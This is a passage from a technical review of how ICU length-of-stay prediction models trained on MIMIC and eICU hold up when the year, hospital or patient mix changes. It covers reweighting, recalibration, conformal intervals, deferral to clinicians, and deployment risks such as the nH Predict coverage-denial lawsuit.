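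| AUROC | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stay, recurrent network | 0.661 | 0.635 | 0.623 | 0.564 |
| Long stay, logistic regression | 0.620 | 0.600 | 0.585 | 0.549 |
| Death, recurrent network | 0.745 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.777 |
| Death, logistic regression | 0.696 | 0.684 | 0.693 | 0.690 |

By 2017–2019, the length-of-stay models were not much better than guessing, while the models for death were as good as ever or better. If the inputs had broken, as they did in 2008, both should have got worse. A more likely explanation is that the hospital changed when and how it discharged patients. Very ill patients still looked very ill on the first day, but first-day illness became a weaker predictor of who would still be there on day three. That would be concept shift, but it isn't proven, because the models may have relied on different inputs for the two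 tasks, and some of those inputs may have changed more than others.

The paper was mainly about sepsis, and a change in diagnosis codes caused much of the decline in performance there. The score of a recurrent network that used the codes fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over the same period. The hospital had switched to a new version of the codes in October 2015, and the model's training data didn't include them. When Yang and colleagues removed the codes and retrained, the score fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. The length-of-stay models didn't use diagnosis codes, so this switch can't explain their decline.

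Clinicians interviewed by Yang and colleagues suggested that the hospital's partnerships with and acquisitions of several other hospitals were another influence. These changed its patient population and may have changed its ICU procedures. A split by year can therefore contain an unmeasured demographic shift.

### Hospital

In *Predicting Prolonged Length of ICU Stay through Machine Learning*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained models on the multi-hospital eICU database and tested them on MIMIC-III. The Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-III data does not take part in eICU, so the two sets of patients are separate. They defined a prolonged stay as more than three days.

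The inputs were the 17 variables of an established severity score, such as age, type of admission, blood pressure and sodium level. For measurements repeated during the first day, the model received the lowest and highest values. Boosted trees did best, with an AUROC of 0.742 on held-back eICU patients and 0.747 on MIMIC-III. Calibration was also almost unchanged, with a Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) of 0.164 in eICU and 0.166 in MIMIC-III.

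This is the best transfer result of the five papers. It also compares well with the random forest that Wang and colleagues trained and tested on MIMIC-III data from Boston, which had an AUROC of 0.736 for the same three-day threshold, although the cohorts differed. Wu and colleagues excluded patients who died in the ICU and the longest 1% of stays, so performance in clinical use could be worse.

The in-distribution test was also harder than usual because it mixed patients from many hospitals with different discharge practices, which probably lowered the AUROC of 0.742. MIMIC-III covers only one hospital, in Boston. Moving a model there could lower its AUROC because the hospital is new to it and raise it because discharge practices are more uniform, with a net change close to zero. The result also covers only transfer to Boston. A model trained there and tested on 208 other hospitals would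 encounter a much wider range of practices than it had learned from.

Gardner and colleagues also tried splitting their sepsis data by the two hospitals it came from, and found no shift gap in well-tuned models. They then chose a different split for the benchmark. Choices like this may make successful transfers less visible than failures.

A more recent study shows how an average over several hospitals can mislead. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted in-hospital deaths from first-day data in 106,488 eICU records from 82 hospitals. They tested each model on hospitals not used to train it. Their method gives each patient a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one 90% of the time. They measured how far the method missed this target among patients with and without a particular measurement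 on record.

Setting the method's threshold separately for those two groups reduced the average error for all three types of model when You and colleagues pooled the test hospitals. When they scored each hospital separately, the error fell by less for two types and rose for the third.

Pooled results can hide errors in length-of-stay predictions at individual hospitals. Suppose a model overestimates the rate of long stays by 5 percentage points at hospital A and underestimates it by 5 points at hospital B. If both have 1,000 patients, the error in the pooled rate is zero, although neither hospital can rely on the predictions.

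Pooling also gives most weight to the hospitals where a group is common. Take only patients without a lactate test, and suppose that A has 800 of them and B has 200, with the same errors as before. The pooled error for this group is

(800 × 5 − 200 × 5) / 1,000 = 3 points

The general rule that You and colleagues derive is

pooled error = average error across hospitals + covariance between (group's share at a hospital / its average share) and (error at that hospital)

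The average across hospitals weights each hospital by its total number of patients. In the example, this average is zero and the covariance is 3. A hospital with many untested patients thus dominates the published figure for all untested patients. A test across several hospitals should report prevalence, AUROC and calibration for each hospital as well as the pooled number.

The study also splits MIMIC-IV by care unit, with 58,879 patients in six units. Each model trained on two units and was tested on a third. With an ordinary single threshold, the average error in the worse of the two patient groups was between 5.8 and 8.3 points, compared with 2.9 to 4.0 points across eICU hospitals. However, the eICU figures pool about sixteen test hospitals, whose errors can cancel, while each MIMIC-IV figure comes from testing one unit at a time. The eICU models also trained on far more sites. The higher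 errors in MIMIC-IV therefore don't show that units in one hospital differ more than hospitals do.

### Why some transfers hold

The length-of-stay results use different measures, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but their directions are.

| Split | Inputs | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance (Gardner and colleagues, LightGBM) | laboratory results and vital signs | accuracy −3.4 points |
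| Care unit (Schrouff and colleagues) | 59,351 features | accuracy +1.1 points |
| Year (Nestor and colleagues, random forest) | raw items | AUROC down by up to 0.10 |
| Year (Nestor and colleagues, random forest) | grouped items | AUROC down by up to 0.03 |
| Year (Yang and colleagues, recurrent network) | raw items | AUROC −0.10 |
| Hospital (Wu and colleagues) | 17 severity variables | AUROC +0.005 |

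Changing the hospital harmed performance less here than changing the year within one hospital. Successful transfer evidently depends on the inputs meaning the same thing in both datasets, not on distance. Wu and colleagues used a few standard measurements and matched them by hand between the two databases, whereas the raw items from 2007 had no counterparts in 2009. Nestor and colleagues note that earlier studies of transfer between hospitals also assumed largely matching inputs, either because the hospitals used the same record system or because the samples were very large.

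A model's predictions can get worse even when the inputs match, if the hospital starts to discharge similar patients earlier or later. This probably explains the decline in MIMIC-IV. Training on many hospitals may offer some protection, because one hospital's discharge practices then have little influence on the model. None of the five papers isolates this effect. A researcher could do so by training one model on a single eICU hospital and another on the same number of patients from fifty eICU hospitals, then testing both on patients in Boston.

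### What a split inside one hospital cannot show

Splitting MIMIC by insurance or care unit changes the patients but leaves most of their surroundings the same. Cardiac and trauma patients at the Boston hospital depend on the same wards and nursing homes to take them after intensive care, and the same laboratory analyses their blood. If a shortage of ward beds adds a day to many stays, it can do so in both the training and test sets, and the model then appears to transfer well.

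Splitting MIMIC also can't show how the links between subgroups and long stays differ at other hospitals. Medicaid rules vary by state, so holding out Medicaid patients in Boston can't show how long Medicaid patients in Texas wait for a rehabilitation place. At one eICU hospital, more than half of the patients are Black, and no split of MIMIC can reproduce both that patient mix and the referral patterns behind it.

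A failed test within one hospital is more informative than a passed one, because if a model performs poorly in another unit of the same hospital, there is little reason to trust it in a different hospital. Of the splits available in MIMIC, the split by year is most like a move between hospitals, because discharge habits, staff and record systems can all change within one hospital over a decade.

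## Correcting a model for a new population

A hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data can try to correct a model before using it. Its options depend on whether it has no data of its own, patient records without outcomes, a few hundred stays of known length, or enough stays to retrain the model.

Length-of-stay outcomes are available quickly. An ICU that runs the model on four patients a day will know within two months which of 200 stays lasted more than 2.5 days. Corrections that don't require outcome data are therefore most useful in the first weeks at a new site or just after an abrupt change.

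### Robust training

Without data from the new hospital, researchers can only try to train a robust model, for instance with an invariance penalty or Group DRO. If they have unlabelled records from that hospital, they can also train the model so that its scores or internal features have similar distributions for the original and new patients.

Guo and colleagues tested both approaches on the year groups in MIMIC-IV. They trained neural networks on patients from 2008–2016 to predict four outcomes, including stays of more than three days, and tested them on patients from 2017–2019. Between the first and last year groups, the share of long stays rose from 29.8% to 35.2% and the share of White patients fell from 75% to 61%. The researchers compared ordinary training with five robust methods, three of which could also use 100 to 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019.

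None of the methods made the models more robust. AUROC differed from that of ordinary training by −0.003 to 0.050. The 0.050 is probably a loss, since a gain that large would contradict this conclusion. Tuning on validation data tended to produce penalties too small to affect training much, and larger penalties did not help. Gardner and colleagues found much the same for robust methods in TableShift.

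One likely reason is that matching distributions assumes the old and new patients should get similar scores. If more of the new patients have long stays, their scores should be higher overall, and a penalty that prevents this makes the predictions worse.

### Reweighting by subgroup share

If the hospital knows its demographic mix, the researcher can retrain the model on the original data and give each patient the weight

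weight = subgroup's share at the new hospital / subgroup's share in training

If subgroup B makes up 20% of the training data and 60% of the new hospital's patients, each patient in B counts three times. Patients in A, whose share falls from 80% to 40%, count half.

Reweighting the training patients to match the new hospital works if only the mix of subgroups has changed and similar patients within each subgroup stay as long as before. It helps most with a simple model that has to compromise between subgroups, because the weights move the compromise towards the new hospital's patients. A flexible model that already fits each subgroup well gains little. If the link between subgroup and long stays has reversed, reweighting doesn't help, because the training patients still show the old link.

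Large weights also make the model depend on few patients. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective n = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Black patients account for 10.7% of the roughly 66,000 MIMIC-IV stays in the cohort of Bharti and colleagues. Reweighting these stays to match the eICU hospital where 53% of patients are Black gives each Black patient's stay a weight of about 5 and leaves an effective sample of 23,000, which is still ample. If the target were instead a hospital in Hawaii where 20% of patients were Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, compared with 0.1% in MIMIC-IV, about 66 stays would each get a weight of 200. Those stays would carry a fifth of the total weight in training, and the effective sample would shrink to 1,600.

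Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, compared sample reweighting with other fairness methods for predicting death in MIMIC-IV. Reweighting kept AUROC and accuracy high and reduced false alarms almost to zero, but median sensitivity across ethnic groups fell to between 15% and 45%, compared with 70% to 96% for the other methods.

The loss of sensitivity is probably less serious than it looks. The original model gave roughly a quarter of the survivors a risk above 50%, although only 11% of the test patients died, so its probabilities were much too high. Reweighting may have lowered the probabilities without harming how well the model ranked patients by risk. If so, a lower decision cut-off would recover much of the lost sensitivity.

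The same paper balanced the data by removing patients until every combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance had as many patients as the smallest one. It then retrained only the last part of the network on the remaining patients. In the test set, the smallest of the 30 combinations had 9 patients out of 4,400. If the proportions were similar in training, balancing kept about 1,100 of 17,883 stays. False alarms among Medicare patients fell from about 31% to 23%, and sensitivity stayed around 80% or higher in each insurance group. However, the test patients came from the same hospital, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work in a new population.

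### Correcting for a known share of long stays

A hospital can count its long stays from admission and discharge times alone, without assembling any of the model's inputs. If prevalence differs from that in training, it can adjust every prediction through the odds, p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × [new prevalence / (1 − new prevalence)] / [old prevalence / (1 − old prevalence)]

If a model was trained on data in which 40% of stays were long and a hospital's figure is 20%, the hospital corrects each prediction by multiplying its odds by 0.375, the ratio of the new prevalence odds (0.25) to the old (0.667). A prediction of 50% has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.375, a probability of 27%. For the change in prevalence that Guo and colleagues observed, from 29.8% to 35.2%, the factor is 1.28, and a prediction of 30% becomes 35%.

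The correction assumes label shift, in which only the proportions of long-stay and short-stay patients change. A fall in the prevalence of long stays can also have other causes. Suppose half the training patients are very ill, with a 60% chance of a long stay, and half are mildly ill, with a 20% chance. The prevalence of long stays is then 40%. If it falls to 20%, the correction lowers the predictions from 60% to 36% for very ill patients and from 20% to 9% for mildly ill patients.

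| Why prevalence fell to 20% | True chance, very ill | True chance, mildly ill | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ICU takes over another unit's short-stay patients, who resemble its own | 36% | 9% | exactly right |
| The ICU now admits only mildly ill patients | none admitted | 20% | replaces a correct prediction with 9% |
| A new step-down unit takes very ill patients sooner | 20% | 20% | wrong for both groups |

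In the last case, the corrected predictions still add up to about 22 long stays per 100 patients, close to the actual 20, so a planner who checked only the total would not notice the problem. This is a serious weakness for predicting length of stay, because discharge arrangements often differ between hospitals.

A hospital that doesn't know its prevalence can estimate it from unlabelled records under the same label-shift assumption. A model with 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity flags 70% of long stays and 30% of short ones. If it flags 38% of the new patients, prevalence is (0.38 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 20%. But with 500 patients, the 95% interval is about 11 points either way. Counting the actual long stays gives a more precise estimate that doesn't rely on label shift, although the correction still does.

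### Recalibration with a few hundred outcomes

Once the hospital has some outcomes, it can learn the correction from them. The usual method fits

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

to its own patients. Changing only *a* shifts every prediction in the same direction, like the odds correction, but with a shift estimated from real outcomes. The slope *b* also makes the predictions more or less extreme. Two hundred outcomes at 35% prevalence determine the overall rate to within about 7 percentage points, so small samples are suitable only for correcting large errors.

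Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces the scores with observed frequencies and requires only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose four equally large groups of patients, ordered from lowest to highest score, have long-stay rates of 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both 25%.

Neither method improves the model's ranking, which can matter a lot when a link reverses. In the earlier Bayes example, isotonic regression on all patients after the reversal would give everyone a 50% chance of a long stay, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling patients apart.

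Recalibrating each subgroup separately would fully correct the model in that example. Within each subgroup, patients with the clinical sign still have higher scores than those without it, and only the overall level of the scores is wrong. But this requires enough outcomes in every subgroup. Of 200 patients with the racial mix of MIMIC-IV, about 21 would be Black, and perhaps 8 of them would have long stays. Recalibrating by subgroup also brings race back into the prediction, which has the same drawbacks as using race as an input.

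Correcting a model for a new population requires outcomes from that population. A fairness adjustment that Schrouff and colleagues fitted to patients in general units made age differences worse in cardiac units.

### Retraining and borrowed data

If the model ranks patients poorly, the hospital needs to retrain it, and recent records are more useful for this than older ones. In the study by Guo and colleagues, extending the training data from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised AUROC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049 across the four outcomes. Part of that gain may come from training on three times as many patients.

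A second comparison gives stronger evidence for using recent data. Networks trained on about 7,000 patients from 2017–2019 mostly beat those trained on about 20,000 from 2008–2016, by up to 0.071. The exceptions were in predicting death and ventilation, so the networks trained on recent data did better on length of stay. Guo and colleagues note that this is a best case, because a hospital can't train on patients from the period it is about to predict.

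A hospital with too few patients to train a model might add records from elsewhere. Tan and colleagues examined whether this helps every racial subgroup. For each of 12 eICU hospitals, they trained a model on 1,000 local patients and measured the change in accuracy after adding 1,000 patients from each available source. They then repeated the comparison with isotonic recalibration on 200 held-out patients. The table shows the average change for logistic regression, in percentage points, without and with recalibration.

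| Subgroup | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 / +3.4 | +0.6 / +1.5 | −4.1 / −5.9 |
| White | +2.3 / +2.8 | +0.7 / +2.2 | −3.4 / +1.2 |
| Other | +6.1 / +8.7 | +1.2 / +0.1 | −3.4 / −13.0 |

Adding data can make a model less accurate for some groups. At one hospital, every added source raised accuracy for White and Black patients but lowered it for the "other" group. The figures in the best-source column are also optimistic, because the best source was chosen after seeing the test results.

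The paper concludes that combining data selection with recalibration also improves the worst outcomes. The table supports this only for White patients, and the worst results for the other two groups became worse after recalibration. The 200 patients used to recalibrate came from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data, and most were probably White. A curve fitted mainly to one group at two hospitals may well be a poor fit for another group at one of them.

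Tan and colleagues tried to predict which sources would help. For logistic regression, the gap between the share of patients the model flagged and the share who had the outcome was a better guide than the similarity of the two hospitals' patients or the number or share of patients from the subgroup, none of which was reliable. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because if a model flags 50% of a subgroup and only 30% have the outcome, at least 20% of its predictions must be wrong. Calculating the gap also requires outcomes from the subgroup at the new hospital.

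The researchers repeated the experiment by predicting deaths in MIMIC-IV, treating admission types as sources. When they added emergency patients to the training data for a model of urgent admissions, accuracy fell by 4.2 points for one group. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether this was the Asian or the Black group, but the urgent admissions included only 12 Asian and 17 Black patients, so the drop amounts to less than one patient in either case.

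### Intervals instead of a correction

A hospital that can't correct the model can at least measure how far its predictions miss. Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval around each new prediction. Suppose that for nine patients the predicted length of stay was wrong by

0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.9, 2.6 and 6.0 days.

If the tenth patient comes from the same population as the other nine, their error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking from smallest to largest. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth-smallest of the nine known errors, 2.6 days, is therefore at least 80%. Using that error as the margin, a prediction of 3.5 days has an 80% interval from 0.9 to 6.1 days. A 90% interval needs a margin of 6.0 days, the largest of the nine errors.

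The coverage guarantee holds no matter how poor the model is, but only on average over all patients. If the intervals cover 95% of subgroup A and only 45% of subgroup B, and B makes up a tenth of patients, overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantee fails if the new patients come from a different population.

Online methods address the second problem by adjusting the margin after each outcome. For 90% coverage, a simple rule widens the margin by 0.9 units after a miss and narrows it by 0.1 after a hit. These changes balance when one interval in ten misses. GCACI, an existing method, extends this approach to subgroups by keeping a separate number for each group and adding those that apply to the patient. The margin for a White woman with Medicare is therefore the sum of three numbers.

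The size of these steps is hard to choose in advance, so Bharti and colleagues developed POGO, which replaces the steps with a betting scheme. POGO keeps a notional sum of money for each group and uses it to bet on whether the next interval will miss the true value. After a run of misses, the winnings increase the sum, which widens the group's margin.

They tested it on about 26,000 MIMIC-IV stays. The target was 90% coverage in every race, insurance and sex group.

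| Method | Coverage in the worst group | Average interval size |
|---|---|---|
| No subgroups | 86.4% | 4.91 |
| GCACI | 89.8% | 6.50 |
| POGO | 87.0% | 4.94 |

The interval sizes have no stated unit but are presumably margins in days on either side of the prediction. That would fit the model's average error of 2.23 days. A predicted stay of three days would then have an interval from zero to about eight days, which is of little use for planning the use of a single bed.

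POGO barely improves coverage over the method that ignores subgroups. GCACI nearly reaches the target coverage, but its intervals are about a third wider. These differences may be due to chance, because the "multiple" race group had only about 23 test stays, so one stay changes its coverage by about four percentage points.

The method's mathematical guarantee shows the same limit. For a group with n patients and a 90% target, coverage can miss the target by at most

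(U + √(0.18 × n × U)) / n

where U depends on the length of the data stream, the number of groups and the largest possible error. It is about 23 here if no prediction is wrong by more than 140 days. This gives 1.7 percentage points for White patients and 4.7 for Black patients. For the "multiple" group the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The random patient order also meant that the test contained no real change over time.

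*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (Yi, Tang and Wang, 2025) builds prediction intervals under a shift between insurance types in MIMIC-III. The outcome is an organ-failure score from 0 to 24, not length of stay. The method uses data from 9,580 patients with private, government or self-pay insurance to build intervals for 4,500 patients with Medicaid or Medicare. It could use the scores of only some of those 4,500 patients.

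The method estimates how much more or less common each score is in the second group, then reweights past errors accordingly. Like the odds correction, it assumes that patients with a given outcome look alike in both groups. This assumption failed for race, which was related to insurance even among patients with the same score, so Yi and colleagues made separate predictions for each racial group.

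Intervals based only on the first insurance group were meant to cover 90% of the second but covered 83.3% to 88.7%, depending on race. The new method's intervals covered 89.2% to 91.5%. Its largest advantage was for Asian patients, for whom its interval was 7.6 points wide, compared with 13.3 points for an interval based only on the 141 Asian patients in the second insurance group. The assumption is more plausible for organ failure, which directly affects laboratory results, than for length of stay.

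### Deferring to clinicians

A hospital can also use only the predictions that the model is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians. Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, tested a "trust gate" that does this by combining the model's confidence with scores for the quality of its explanation and for agreement with clinical guidelines. Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, so a 20% chance of a long stay means 80% confidence in a short one.

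A logistic regression model predicted which stays in MIMIC-IV would last over 72 hours, and 222 of its 1,000 test predictions were wrong. The gate deferred 235 predictions and left 141 errors among the other 765. Deferring the 235 least confident predictions instead left 140 errors, and deferring 235 at random left 170 on average. The gate and the confidence rule made the same decision for 99.4% of patients.

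The two extra scores had almost no effect within a model because they hardly varied between patients, but they could still change how many predictions passed the gate. In two analyses of the same task, the gate passed 76.5% of predictions when the average explanation score was 0.37, and 37.4% when it was 0.25. Physicians' ratings of explanations from a separate mortality model showed no relation to the computed score, though those explanations contained errors.

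Relying on confidence also has limits, because almost two-thirds of the wrong predictions had high enough confidence to pass the gate. For their main estimate, Yu and colleagues assumed that clinicians would correct 80% of the errors in deferred cases, which seems optimistic for length of stay. Two of their example patients had a 43% predicted chance of a long stay, but only one stayed long. A clinician may find such cases as hard to tell apart as the model did.

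Another tested rule is designed to guarantee a maximum error rate. The hospital sets an error limit, such as 20%, and uses patients with known outcomes to find the lowest confidence level at which a statistical test shows that the error rate is below the limit. The rule then uses only predictions that reach that level. With a 20% limit and 200 such predictions, the test requires that no more than about 12% of them be wrong. At that limit, the rule used only 15% of length-of-stay predictions on average, and in half of the trials it used none. With a 10% limit, it used 86–97% of mortality predictions, but only about one patient in ten died, so predicting survival for everyone would nearly meet that limit.

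After a shift, a model's confidence can become misleading, so deferring uncertain predictions doesn't repair the model. In the Bayes example, if the hospital defers the less confident half or so of predictions (those at 37% and 63%) after the link reverses, the remaining predictions are wrong 63% of the time. The guarantee applies only to patients like those used to set the confidence level, so a new hospital needs outcomes from its own patients to set that level.

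### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Data needed from the new site | Assumption | Evidence on length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | none | what was stable across past groups stays stable | no gain across MIMIC-IV years (Guo and colleagues) |
| Matching old and new patients | unlabelled records | both should get similar scores or features | no gain across MIMIC-IV years (Guo and colleagues) |
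| Reweighting | subgroup shares | length of stay is unchanged for similar patients within each subgroup | none here; mixed results for deaths (Noman and colleagues) |
| Odds correction | prevalence, or unlabelled records to estimate it | long-stay and short-stay patients each look as before | none here; a related method worked for organ failure (Yi and colleagues) |
| Recalibration | a few hundred outcomes | the ranking is still good | none here under a shift |
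| Adding other hospitals' data | outcomes to test each subgroup | the other patients are similar enough | none here; mixed results for deaths in MIMIC-IV (Tan and colleagues) |
| Retraining | thousands of outcomes | future patients resemble recent ones | newer data helped in MIMIC-IV (Guo and colleagues) |
| Online intervals | a steady stream of outcomes | each group has enough patients | 87.0% to 89.8% coverage in the worst group, target 90% (Bharti and colleagues) |
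| Deferral | none for a fixed cut-off; several hundred outcomes for a guarantee | confident predictions are still more often right | errors fell from 22.2% to 18.3% of the predictions used, without a shift (Yu and colleagues) |

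## Deciding whether to deploy, and monitoring the model in use

Even an accurate, well-corrected model can do harm, depending on how the hospital uses its predictions. A false "short" is a patient who stays past the label threshold although the model predicted a short stay. A false "long" is the reverse. The two errors harm different parties when predictions are used for bed planning, discharge planning, comparisons between units or rationing.

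### The same error in four uses

| Use | False "short" | False "long" |
|---|---|---|
| Bed planning | The hospital promises the bed to a surgical patient and has to cancel the operation | The hospital postpones an operation and the bed stands empty |
| Discharge planning | Staff start looking for a rehabilitation place too late, and the patient waits for it | Staff prepare for needs that never arise, or book the ward bed too late |
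| Comparing units | The unit looks slow | The unit looks efficient |
| Rationing | An insurer stops paying while the patient still needs care | A scarce bed goes to someone with a shorter forecast |

Prediction errors matter least in bed planning, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model wrongly predicts short stays for two patients and long stays for two others in a twelve-bed unit, the planner still has the right number of long stays.

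Errors don't cancel in discharge planning, where each patient either gets help or doesn't. The relative cost of the two errors should determine the decision cut-off:

cut-off = cost of a false "long" / (cost of a false "long" + cost of a false "short")

Suppose early planning takes one hour of staff time, and starting late for a long-stay patient adds four. The cut-off for planning early is then 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. For a patient with a 30% chance of a long stay, planning early wastes 0.7 hours on average and waiting adds 1.2, so staff should start early. A hospital that keeps the usual cut-off of 50% would not plan early for this patient.

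When managers compare units, they judge each one against its predicted length of stay, so a systematic error in the prediction most affects the unit that treats the most patients of the affected kind. Survival is a well-known source of such errors. Suppose two units each admit ten equally sick patients, and survivors stay 12 days while the others die on day 2. If one unit saves eight patients and the other saves four, their average stays are 10 and 6 days, so the unit with more deaths looks better when managers consider only length of stay.

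The Critical Care Outcomes Prediction Model, published in April 2025, is meant to correct this. Its developers trained it on a research database of more than 600,000 patients from 329 ICUs, not on MIMIC. It uses 27 predictors and treats death and discharge as competing events. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Machine Learning Helps Develop Better ICU Benchmarking Model* (2025) reports that the model had smaller average errors than three other models for both survivors and non-survivors. For patients who died, the older models often explained almost none of the variation in length of stay.

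Omar Badawi, who wrote the article, led the team that built the model. The article reports no case of a unit changing its practice because of the new comparison. It also describes problems that no algorithm removes. Some patients occupy an ICU bed while receiving a lower level of care. Doctors in one unit may record a lung infection as pneumonia while doctors in another record it as sepsis, which changes the expected stay. Badawi therefore prefers to rely on physiological measurements, even if this makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

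Rationing care is the most dangerous use of the model, because the people harmed by an error are the least able to correct it. A planner with a wrong forecast finds out within days and can move a patient, whereas a patient whose insurer stops paying has to appeal while ill.

### What happened in practice

The best-documented near miss happened at the University of Chicago's hospital and concerned whole hospital stays, not intensive care. Analysts there wanted to predict which patients could leave earliest, so that case managers could clear obstacles to their discharge. UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal* reports that adding patients' postcodes to the clinical data made the model more accurate. But patients from poor or mainly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have sent case managers to patients who were on average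 whiter, richer and better educated. The analysts noticed this before it did any harm and worked with the hospital's equity committee on a formal review of such models.

An audit of accuracy by subgroup would not have caught the problem, because the predictions could have been accurate in every group. Suppose 50 of every 100 patients from richer areas and 30 of every 100 from poorer areas will have short stays, and a model predicts every case correctly. If the hospital helps the patients predicted to have short stays, it helps 50% of the richer group and 30% of the poorer group. To help 40% of both, it would have to pass over ten patients per 100 in the richer group who qualify and include ten per 100 in the poorer group who don't.

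Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, use the Chicago case to distinguish equal performance from equal allocation, and point out that a model generally can't satisfy both. One of them, Marshall Chin of the University of Chicago, suggests equalising the help by using different cut-offs for different groups. A simpler remedy may be to send case managers to the patients most likely to have long stays instead. The same probabilities would then direct more help to poorer neighbourhoods. Whether that also saves the most bed-days depends on which patients' discharges a case manager can speed up, and a length-of-stay prediction doesn't show that.

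The most serious dispute is about rationing care. nH Predict estimates how much care patients will need after they leave hospital, for example in a rehabilitation facility, and is not an intensive-care model. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, acquired it in 2020 when it bought the company naviHealth. Families of patients in the insurer's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for people who qualify for Medicare) sued in November 2023. They allege that the companies used the program to deny coverage in breach of the insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

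The company denies this. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, its health-services arm, described the tool as a guide to the help a patient may need and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

Much therefore depends on how freely staff could depart from the estimate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarises an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. No model of individual stays discussed so far comes near that precision, so a target this tight would turn a rough forecast into a limit. The 1% goal is an allegation from reporting on internal documents, and no court has yet tested it.

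The case has moved slowly. In September 2025 the court refused to split the exchange of evidence into two stages. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents about its AI-driven claims process. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* takes the ruling as a sign that such tools may have to be opened to inspection.

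In their latest argument, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families' lawyers say that members overpaid for their plans because they paid for a promised review of claims and got nH Predict instead. That claim depends on what the insurer promised, so it might survive even if the model is accurate. The insurer wants to answer with the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. A *Scheduling Order* (2026) issued on 1 September allowed the insurer to add this defence and gave the families until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

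No court has decided whether the tool caused wrongful denials, and the case was still a proposed class action in autumn 2026. In May, the court set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for asking to certify the class and December 2027 for being ready for trial (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may have changed, because the court told the parties in its September ruling to propose extensions, and Georgetown Law's case tracker lists another scheduling order on 18 September.

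Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, notes that posts about a "90% error rate" were circulating again that month. If that figure is the share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge overturned, it would not mean that nine in ten of the model's forecasts were wrong, because it covers only people who appealed, who probably had stronger cases than those who didn't.

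There is also some evidence of benefit, again for hospital stays in general. In one system of seven hospitals, more than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use discharge predictions in their daily patient reviews. The software updates the predictions every morning and shows them with explanations and colour-coded alerts. After adoption, the average stay fell by 0.67 days per patient, and the hospitals expect to gain $55 million to $72 million a year. The predictions may not have caused the fall, since staff training and other efforts to shorten stays can coincide with a new tool. It is useful to compare the results with those in units that adopt the tool later.

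Another tool, described in NYU Langone's *Faster Discharge Planning Has Potential to Reduce Patient Stress*, reads AI-written summaries of patients' notes and predicts who will need a skilled nursing facility. Nurses who read the summaries without seeing the prediction were 13.5 times more likely to flag patients whom the model scored as high-risk. That is encouraging, but if a summary omits something important, the nurse and the model both miss it. The researchers' next step was to test the model in real care.

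None of these tools is a model of ICU stays trained on MIMIC, and no such model is known to be in clinical use. The MIMIC studies, including the trust-gate study by Yu and colleagues, are retrospective.

### Before the model affects patients

The literature contains little external validation, so a hospital has to produce most of the evidence itself. Rajkomar and colleagues recommend first assessing a model's usefulness "without affecting patients", which is often called a silent trial. The model runs on live records and stores its predictions, but nobody caring for the patients sees them.

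1. Before the trial, write down who will use the prediction and for what, the label threshold and decision cut-off, and the results that would count as failure. Include a simple comparison, such as the charge nurse's own guess at the same hour.

2. Run the model at the planned hour on whatever data have arrived by then, and save each prediction with its inputs. This exposes faults that a cleaned research dataset conceals. When Yu and colleagues moved their 36 inputs to the eICU database, 91.7% of temperatures were missing and the software filled in the median. A live feed with the same gap would go on producing plausible probabilities.

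3. Check what staff will see as well as the numbers. In a separate mortality model that Yu and colleagues used to test explanations, one template printed Fahrenheit temperatures with a Celsius label and described normal temperatures as fever. The explanations also listed sodium as raising the risk in almost every case, whatever its value.

4. Compare calibration, sensitivity and precision across subgroups, and count who would have received help. UChicago Medicine notes that poorer patients often divide their care between hospitals, so one hospital's records of them are less complete and predictions may be less accurate.

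5. Hold a launch review that can say no. Rajkomar and colleagues would include representatives of the patients at risk of harm.

Subgroup results need far more patients than most hospitals expect. For an accuracy of 70% measured on n patients, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

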